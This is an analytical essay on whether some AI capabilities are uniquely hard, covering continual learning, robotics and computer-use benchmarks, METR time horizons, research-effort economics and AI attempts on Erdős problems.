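In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argues for updating weights, but first gives the case against it. New employees may take six months to become useful, but perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't absurd. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 125 working days would take in 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens. The longest contexts that Transformer describes hold one or two million tokens, so they would have to become ten or twenty times longer, and longer still to include everything the employee saw and heard.

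Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects larger systems to achieve something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method. If he is right, AI research will bypass the barrier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that AI could transform the world without continual learning, which could be true even if the barrier remains.

Patel raises three objections. Models often perform worse when their contexts are very long, which Amodei attributes to training them on shorter ones. The stored information also keeps growing as a model learns from more users. People instead compress what they learn, which Patel thinks helps them apply it to new cases. Finally, what a model learns at one company doesn't improve its work at the next unless the lesson is trained into its weights.

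The first objection is an engineering problem that companies might overcome by training on longer texts. The point about compression is more fundamental, because even a perfect record of six months' work doesn't provide the skill gained by doing it. Patel illustrates this with a series of saxophone students, each of whom plays once and leaves notes for the next. However good the notes are, no student will play well on the first attempt.

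Patel's saxophone example suits his argument because playing the instrument depends on physical skills that are hard to put into words. A language model starts with a huge range of skills and may only need to be told which ones a job requires. Notes should work best in that case, though they can still fail. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement because its summary of earlier work left out the reason for making it.

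In Epoch's game, models given an experienced player's strategy guide gained only 2 to 3.5 points out of 21. Epoch later wrote more specific, step-by-step instructions and saw a larger improvement. Good notes can therefore raise performance, but in this game a person had to write them, and the models' own notes had barely helped.

Updating weights can also make models less efficient to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel estimates that some models run efficiently only when more than 2,400 requests use the same weights at once. An individual with a personal set of weights might therefore need over 100 times as much computing for each answer. A firm with thousands of workers and AI agents could share one set and avoid most of this extra computing.

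Customers also want a product that behaves consistently over time. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. A company with a method that works in the laboratory could therefore reasonably decide not to sell it, so the absence of a product is weak evidence that the research has failed.

### Douglas's prediction in December 2026

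By the standard of test scores, the published results don't support Douglas. The best result on Continual Learning Bench was about a quarter of the possible gain, and the models in Epoch's original test didn't improve at all. But these results are from June and July, and models have changed since. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest leading model in early December. The tests also have no agreed pass mark, so people could still disagree about what a much higher score showed.

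Reliable use in the world is a harder standard to meet. In August 2026, Patel was still writing that continual learning had yet to arrive. If notes and stored conversations count as learning, AI systems arguably already learn on the job in programming, where much of what a worker needs to know is in text. Even so, these systems would fall short of Patel's video editor, who picks up an employer's taste over months without anyone writing it down.

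The strictest standard, a general mechanism, is the furthest from being met. Liu's version requires a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn from the data without overwriting what it learned before. Hope and sparse memory fine-tuning both made progress on the last requirement. But the researchers still chose the training data, and neither experiment showed a model learning a new job in an ordinary workplace.

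Douglas's prediction therefore looked likely to fail by all three standards, unless a company announced something much better in the last weeks of the year or already had a private method that worked. Its failure would count against his deadline more than against the general claim about focused effort. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years, but the push to make large language models learn after release is much more recent. If serious effort began in mid-2025, the barrier has already lasted longer than the six months allowed by one version of the claim. The version that allows "a few years" would run until about 2028, which is also the even-odds date in the more optimistic reply to Patel.

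## Are some capabilities uniquely hard for AI?

Someone who calls a capability "uniquely hard" for AI may mean that it is late, slow or stuck. A late capability is far behind the others but improving just as fast, so AI should reach any given level after a delay. A slow one improves at a lower rate and falls further behind each year. A stuck one isn't improving at all, and more money and computing power will do little until somebody has a new idea. Late capabilities usually fit the claim that focused effort overcomes barriers within a few years, slow ones may not, and stuck ones don't.

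Researchers have made this kind of argument about physical skills, about tasks that nobody can repeat, and about the ability to originate ideas.

### Perception and movement

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test at an adult's level, but could hardly give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by arguing that evolution had refined perception and movement for up to a billion years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The skills people find effortless may therefore be the hardest to build. Moravec still thought machines would eventually gain them, and he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years.

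Recent tests of language models support his observation. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave models control of several robots, most of them simulated. When the models had to steer a robot arm's gripper directly, they completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid robot up from the floor. The researchers made these tests easier by pausing the simulation while the model chose each movement. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models needed at least two and a half seconds to make one.

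Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test. Each model practises every task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its own notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten unfamiliar scenes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best of nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Astra played a toy piano perfectly. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In every successful attempt at putting a box on a shelf, the model pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

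Moravec's explanation fits the evidence less well than his observation does. If a skill's evolutionary age made it hard, walking should be harder than using hands, because animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any primate could grasp an object. The humanoid test showed the opposite. All nine models earned full marks for crossing a warehouse, with a separate controller keeping the robot balanced, while grasping remained a problem throughout. Engineers usually train balance controllers in simulation, where a robot can fall over millions of times without damage. Fingers handling a crumpled shirt are much harder to simulate. The amount of practice available seems to predict which physical skills robots learn first better than evolutionary age does.

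Progress has also been fast recently. GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 46.1 out of 100 in the humanoid test. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*), scored 71.0. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026).

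Playground's headline figure, a ninefold rise in "relative capabilities" over those three months, makes the gain sound larger than it was. The figure refers to the best system's odds of beating π0, a robot model from 2024. Those odds reached about 104 to 1 by November, so the best system went from winning about 92% of comparisons to about 99%.

Scores on robotics benchmarks also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee got GPT-6 Astra to paint a convincing Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The model also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that the model excelled at tasks requiring knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number,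 and struggled with tasks requiring precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. It might not have led if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

Some of the weakness came from the control software rather than the model. In an experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. With better control software and the same model, it succeeded in ten of ten attempts, taking a median of four minutes.

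### Tasks that nobody can replay

In a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel asked why AI had improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, although a program can check the results of both. He argued that a task also has to be replayable, so that an AI system can attempt it thousands of times under identical conditions. To train a model in programming, a company can give a thousand copies of the model the same unfinished project and reset the project after each attempt. But it can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

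A rough calculation shows why so many attempts are necessary. Suppose that one decision in a long task raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, someone would need about 1,600 attempts with that decision and 1,600 without it. Reinforcement learning doesn't test decisions one at a time, but it also has to separate good decisions from luck. A simulated shop can supply thousands of attempts in a day, whereas a politician may run in only a dozen elections in a lifetime, all in different circumstances.

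Patel's hardest cases include building a company, winning court cases and trading profitably. As with the election, nobody can recreate these inside a data centre, and the results may take months or years to arrive. People can still learn such work because they learn so much from each experience. Patel puts the models' sample efficiency during training at about a millionth of a person's. Companies might make up for this in computer use by building simulators, but they can't in business or politics, so he thinks AI systems will need much better sample efficiency to become good at them.

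AI companies are betting that he is wrong, and that general skills such as recovering from mistakes, which models learn on checkable tasks, will carry over to work that nobody can simulate. A company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so inefficient training may not matter if the model learns efficiently within each session.

Patel considers this an open question, but he suspects that the skills won't carry over far enough. Training on short texts doesn't seem to prepare models fully for long ones, and moving from office tasks to founding a company is a much bigger step. Models' recent success on ARC-AGI-3 is limited evidence against his view, because its games give immediate feedback, unlike elections.

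### Computer use as a test case

Patel's explanation makes a prediction. Progress in computer use should speed up once companies have good copies of common websites and applications.

Researchers usually measure this skill with OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which an AI system operates an ordinary desktop computer. People completed about 72% of its tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. The best system completed about 12% at launch and a little over 40% by spring 2025, according to Epoch AI. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% by June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, and 90.2% for the best system of any kind. Models had therefore already passed the human score on the best-known test when Patel called progress slow.

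That test was too easy to settle the matter. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim. It must follow a PDF guide, find receipts and bank charges in different accounts, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

The benchmark has two scores. According to Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint (about 27 per task), while partial credit is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit, at a cost of about $72 a task. On the tasks it didn't complete, it averaged only about 43% partial credit, because the 54.8% includes full credit for the tasks it did complete.

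The typical failure has also changed. In a sample of 550 failures on the first OSWorld, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place. On the new tasks, agents could click and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and fixing mistakes. Computer use looked like a case of Moravec's paradox at first, but the difficulty now is keeping track of a long job.

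It is hard to tell how much agents have improved since June. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists partial scores as high as 77.9%, but the runs use different benchmark versions, task sets and graders. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for the 77.9% run, and the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra covers only an offline subset. Excluding Anthropic's run, the highest full-completion score on the leaderboard in late November was 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. That suggests real progress, though Meta ran a later version of the benchmark with its own software. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents also remain well behind people on OS-Omni, a benchmark from 27 November that includes phones as well as computers.

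These scores don't show that simulated websites have sped up progress. The OSWorld 2.0 team built 31 of them, including email, banking and team chat sites, so people can make such copies in useful numbers. By late 2025, start-ups were also building copies of sites such as Amazon and Gmail for AI companies to train on. Computer-use scores rose during the same period, as Patel would expect, but so did scores on almost everything else, and companies seldom disclose their training tasks. To isolate the effect, a company would have to train the same model with and without the copies and compare the results on websites that nobody had copied.

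Models may also be able to work around the problem. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other programs, and comparatively little on the screen and mouse. If a model can do office work by writing programs, practice at programming will let it partly bypass the barrier, and companies will need fewer copies of websites.

### The ability to originate ideas

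Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that AGI is likely within ten years, thinks AI systems lack something more basic, the ability to originate ideas. He argued this in a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. In his terms, a person has an idea "originarily" if it arises in their own thinking instead of being copied, even if others have already had it. He says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas language models get their concepts from people who already had them.

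Benson-Tilsen believes that test scores can't show whether this ability is missing. In his view, a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found few of them so far. The growing list of tasks models can perform isn't strong evidence that their designs contain the rest of these ideas. Models still did badly on truly new problems, needed huge amounts of data, and achieved much less than a person with the same knowledge would. He asked his opponents to justify the step from success on more and more tasks to success on truly new ones.

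Demski agreed about all three weaknesses. When he discussed category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, models explained textbook material perfectly but made basic mistakes on anything slightly different. But he thought developers could fix this, because they had already changed their methods twice when the old ones approached a limit. A model that only imitates human text can't be expected to do much better than people. Training it on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training it on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because the model can learn from solutions that no person has written or judged.

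A listener compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, because even if Demski had a remedy for every weakness that someone named, he should still expect others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again. He also thought that AI didn't need to overcome every weakness, only those that prevented it from speeding up AI research.

On sample efficiency, Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge. Researchers in the challenge have trained transformers to roughly the level of GPT-2 on about as much language as a person learns from. This shows that models don't need as much data as companies usually give them. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a person with the same exposure to language can do far more than GPT-2 could.

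Demski's examples of AI's weaknesses have become outdated, which supports his argument. He complained that models' attempts to prove new theorems contained hidden errors, but a year later OpenAI claimed that a model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Benson-Tilsen could reply that mathematicians had posed the problem, and that a proof might only combine ideas they already had. OpenAI's experience gives Benson-Tilsen some support. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company estimates that its agents completed 46% of these tasks without help by October 2026, twice as many as in March, but still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments.

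Researchers could test Benson-Tilsen's claim more directly by training a model only on texts written before some important idea existed and seeing whether it came up with the idea. He would find a success hard to explain away, but a failure would be less informative, because too few texts from before the idea might survive to train a capable model.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Arguments that some capabilities are uniquely hard for AI often start from how remarkable the human ability is. People learn from very little data, nobody knows quite how they do it, and evolution took a very long time to produce the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2021 essay, "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI", that facts like these are almost no evidence of how hard it is to build a useful substitute.

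In 1900 someone could have said the same about birds. Their bodies were complicated, their flight was poorly understood, and they used energy more efficiently than any machine. On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested, based on how long evolution had taken to produce wings, that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. They needed a light enough engine, wings with enough lift and a method of steering. They could ignore most of what makes a bird complicated, including its ability to heal itself, live on seeds and land on a branch.

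The analogy weakens Moravec's explanation, which treats evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty. It is also a fair reply to the claim that AI must learn as efficiently as people before it can use a computer, because developers can supply more practice instead. But it doesn't answer Patel's point about elections and new companies. There are few examples of these, so the task itself requires learning from few examples.

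Even if Kokotajlo is right that the mystery of a human ability isn't evidence that a substitute is far away, it isn't evidence that one is near either. Aeroplanes are a memorable example because they worked. Fusion power is a counterexample, because some people in 1955 expected it within two decades and it didn't arrive in that time.

### Do AI abilities improve together?

If AI systems improved at everything together, no capability could stay far behind for long. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Researchers can look for similar correlations in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

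Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger set of benchmarks and found that the single weighted sum of scores that best captured the variation between models accounted for about half of it.

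Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose three models released a year apart score 20%, 50% and 80% in mathematics, and 10%, 40% and 70% in driving a robot. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even if separate teams worked on each skill. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering long periods will show higher correlations for this reason.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. The scores look much the same in both worlds. Amodei's view implies that barriers shrink even when neglected, which should happen only in the deep world.

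Epoch found a second, much weaker pattern, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. These models were unusually good at tasks that involve taking actions, including the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, so the pattern suggests that effort in one area doesn't raise every other skill equally. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch considered it weak evidence for the contingent world.

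Even a very strong general factor wouldn't mean that AI systems were close to mastering every skill, because correlations are evidence about whether abilities improve together, not about how far behind one of them is. In the example above, subtracting ten more points from every robot score would still leave a perfect correlation.

### Time horizons

METR's measure of progress does cover how far behind an ability is. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes half the time. METR assumes that success depends on the task's length as follows:

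chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average b of about 0.6 for software. At that value, a system with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

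METR (2026) estimates that the longest time horizon of any model on its software tasks doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) measured time horizons for other skills.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
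| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use was therefore about two years behind. We would expect this, since closing a fiftyfold gap takes 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. METR found no domain in which progress had stopped.

The same formula suggests that progress in computer use has not stalled, despite the low score on OSWorld 2.0. A rough estimate treats every task as if it had the median length and takes b as 0.6. A little over 40% on two-minute tasks in spring 2025 then implies a horizon of just over one minute. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on similar tasks implies about 12 minutes, and its 20.6% on the 96-minute tasks of OSWorld 2.0 implies about 20. The horizon would then have grown ten- to seventeenfold in about 14 months, doubling roughly every four months. These estimates could easily be wrong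 by a factor of two or more, because METR warns of large errors when tasks are much shorter or longer than the horizon. But a fall from 83.5% to 20.6% is about what steady progress would produce when the tasks become 48 times longer.

Time horizons differ by up to a hundredfold across METR's domains, while doubling times differ only about sevenfold, from three months for one mathematics test to 20 months for Tesla's self-driving. Over time, though, the growth rate matters more. If two skills start with equal horizons and one horizon doubles every three months while the other doubles every 20, the gap between them will exceed a hundredfold within two years.

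### Late, slow or stuck?

The meaning of "uniquely hard" makes a large difference to a forecast. Here is how long a skill would take to close a fiftyfold gap, and so reach the level of today's best skills:

| Type | Doubling time | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 4 months | About 2 years |
| Slow | 20 months | More than 9 years |
| Stuck | None | Unknown |

With several years of comparable scores, a forecaster can distinguish a capability that started late from one that is improving slowly. Computer use seems to have started late, whereas driverless cars appear to be improving slowly in METR's data. However, those driving figures come from Tesla owners, and Waymo is probably well ahead of Tesla.

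It is much harder to tell whether a capability is stuck. In August 2026, Playground's index showed no measurable progress over the previous year on robot tasks requiring precision. Over the next three months, the best system's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold. A score of zero is also weak evidence that a capability is stuck. GPT-6.2 Astra failed all ten of its attempts to load laundry, but a system that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing all ten. Partial credit can reveal improvement before a system completes any task.

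METR found no stuck domain, but this is limited evidence that none exist. Computer use was the only domain in the 2025 comparison with a clearly short horizon, so METR couldn't say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

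The sample is also biased, as Patel's argument implies. Researchers prefer to build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and those same qualities let AI companies train on them. METR's data mostly lacked management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, as well as winning elections and originating ideas. If some capabilities are not improving, they are probably among those that nobody has found a good way to measure.

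## How much do more people, computing and AI researchers speed up a solution?

The simple models of waiting time ignored the parallelisation penalty. Economists who study innovation use an equation that includes it:

rate of progress = θ × L^λ × A^φ

Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to model the productivity of a whole economy, and other economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips.

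- **A** is the current level of the technology, for example the number of transistors on a chip. The rate of progress is how fast A rises.
- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) sets the parallelisation penalty. At 1 there is no penalty, and doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. At 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%.
- **φ** (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help with later ones. If it is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. A team of constant size can keep up the same percentage growth every year only if φ is at least 1.
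- **θ** (theta) is a constant that covers everything else.

To apply the equation to a single barrier, suppose that researchers overcome it when A reaches a certain level, and that 100 researchers would need ten years. If λ is 0.5, 1,000 researchers would progress 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast and finish in about 3.2 years. This is true for any value of φ, because both teams pass through the same levels of A, and the larger team gets through each of them 3.2 times as fast. But the larger team would use about 3,200 researcher-years instead of 1,000.

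| λ | Years with 1,000 researchers | Researcher-years used | Years with 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 1,800 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3,200 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 5,600 | 3.2 |

Even with a severe penalty, therefore, focused effort could still work within a few years, provided that a company can multiply the effort by ten or a hundred. The penalty also reduces the effect of gradual growth. If the number of researchers doubles every year and λ is 0.5, the rate of progress rises by 41% a year. The earlier example assumed an even chance of success after a tenfold increase in cumulative effort. If that increase is measured after applying the penalty, the wait doubles from 3.3 years to 6.6.

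### Why extra people help less than expected

One reason is duplication. If ten teams choose independently among ten equally promising ideas, they will try only about 6.5 different ones on average. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". Teams can avoid some duplication by sharing their plans, but that takes time.

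Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now called Brooks's law. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the recruits, managers have to divide up the tasks again, and more people have to keep one another informed. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a team of 100 contains 4,950.

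Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. It applies best to projects near their deadline, since a recruit who needs six months of training is no use to a project due in three months but could be valuable to one that will last five years. The research equation can't reproduce Brooks's law when λ is positive, because adding people always helps at least a little. It is better suited to teams whose recruits have settled in.

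Some steps also have to follow others. Suppose two of a project's ten years consist of such steps, and people can share the remaining work perfectly. Ten times as many people would need 2.8 years, and no number of people could finish in less than two. The equation has no such limit, so it can overestimate how much very large teams speed up the work.

### Why nobody knows the size of the penalty

The best-known evidence on research effort is about φ, not λ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The industry kept up roughly the same pace for decades, but only by hiring more and more people, which suggests that each doubling was harder than the last. The finding doesn't show how much faster the industry would have gone if it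 had hired all those people at the start, which depends on λ.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate both effects from the same group's data on the whole US economy. They wrote the equation in terms of percentage growth, with β (beta) in place of 1 − φ. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Bloom and colleagues had assumed that λ was 1 and put β at about 3.1. With those values, each doubling of productivity would make the next 1% gain require about 8.6 times as many researchers.

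When Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ from the data, their best estimate was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. That range of uncertainty allows for a severe penalty, no penalty, or even a λ of zero, at which extra researchers make no difference. They took this last possibility as a sign that the number of researchers might be a poor measure of the effort that raised productivity.

λ and β are hard to estimate separately because American productivity and research effort both rose steadily from 1948 to 2014. The correlation between productivity and effort was 0.974, which left about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent data points would. With steady growth, economists can estimate only the ratio λ/β, which was about 0.25 here. A λ of 1 with a β of 4 fits this history as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 2, but a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would initially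 raise the rate of progress tenfold in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second.

Forecasting the effect of a sudden push therefore requires evidence from sudden pushes. Crash programmes provide the closest evidence, but nobody knows how long a small team would have taken to reach the same goals. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, so a λ well below 1 is reasonable. The value of 0.5 in the example is only an illustration.

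### When computing is the limit

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, and those need computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced L in the research equation with a combined measure of effort, F. It depends on the number of researchers, L, and the computing available for experiments, K:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

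Here γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing, and σ (sigma) measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If computing stays fixed and γ is 0.5, effort increases as follows:

| σ | Ten times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
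| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

In the first row, the second tenfold increase in staff adds almost nothing, because people are waiting for computers. The parallelisation penalty then reduces the gain further. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers progress only 1.35 times as fast, and the ten-year problem takes more than seven years.

Researchers can replace some computing by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones, or testing an idea on a small model first. But they can't avoid large experiments when an idea has to work in a very large model and small tests don't reliably predict whether it will. For example, Google tested its continual-learning model Hope only at a small scale, so finding out whether the method works in a leading model probably requires training a much larger version.

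Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. In their model, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing increases computing per employee by σ%. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. The more easily computing can substitute for employees, the more companies should have increased computing per employee in response.

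The first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. The second gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates disagree because they measure computing differently. The first counts computer operations, which became cheaper. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and those models grew faster than prices fell. For example, if the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest model needs 100 times as many operations, an experiment at full size costs ten times more. When companies buy more computing per employee, they therefore seem to be replacing people with cheaper computing under the first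 measure, but paying more just to keep each researcher supplied with experiments under the second.

There is some reason to prefer the second calculation. Allowing for the size of the largest models changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing were the right measure. But the second calculation also depends more heavily on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' experimental computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train finished models. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, but the second calculation relies on changes in that number. They also had only 27 annual observations, and their staff numbers included people who weren't researchers.

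The true proportion may be very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the assumed proportion is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the estimate of σ will be little affected, but a proportion that changed over time could badly distort it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the question by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more computing. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

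### AI systems and the Erdős problems

A company can start a thousand copies of an AI model in minutes without having to train each one, which removes one cause of the parallelisation penalty. But copies of the same model are likely to produce the same ideas, and they use computing that could have gone to experiments.

Mathematics is a good field for seeing what this effort achieves, because most mathematical research needs no laboratory. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 Erdős problems on his website, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. These problems provide something close to a natural experiment, because AI systems suddenly brought a lot of new effort to problems that mathematicians had studied to very different degrees.

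Most reports of AI solving such problems omit the failures. To measure the success rate, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a list of 68 conjectures fixed in advance. Bloom chose the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

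GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, which ran the test, then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different software. Astra solved five conjectures in total:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
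| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with a budget of about $20,000 for the original test. Spending over ten times as much raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,000 in total, so nearly all the money went on failures. Most of the expense came from not knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve.

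Repeating an attempt helped with some problems, but 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all. We would expect this if copies of a model tend to fail for the same reasons, but it could also mean that those problems are much harder. Requiring Lean makes some failures less informative, because a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

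### Hard problems or neglected ones?

According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved before this test were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website listed them, and the solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. In Cotton-Barratt's box model, such neglected problems should be solved quickly, because an AI system can soon put in many times the little effort that people have spent on them.

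This doesn't explain all the successes. Three of the earlier problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Thomas Bloom estimated that AI systems had solved three to five problems of this calibre by August.

Most of the 68 conjectures on his list had also received a lot of attention over several decades. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set could be at most some fixed factor smaller than the largest in a set of powers of two with as many members. Astra disproved this by showing that it can be smaller by any factor if the set has enough members.

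How much attention a problem has received is only a rough guide to its difficulty, though. The argument that disproved problem 74 was elementary, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

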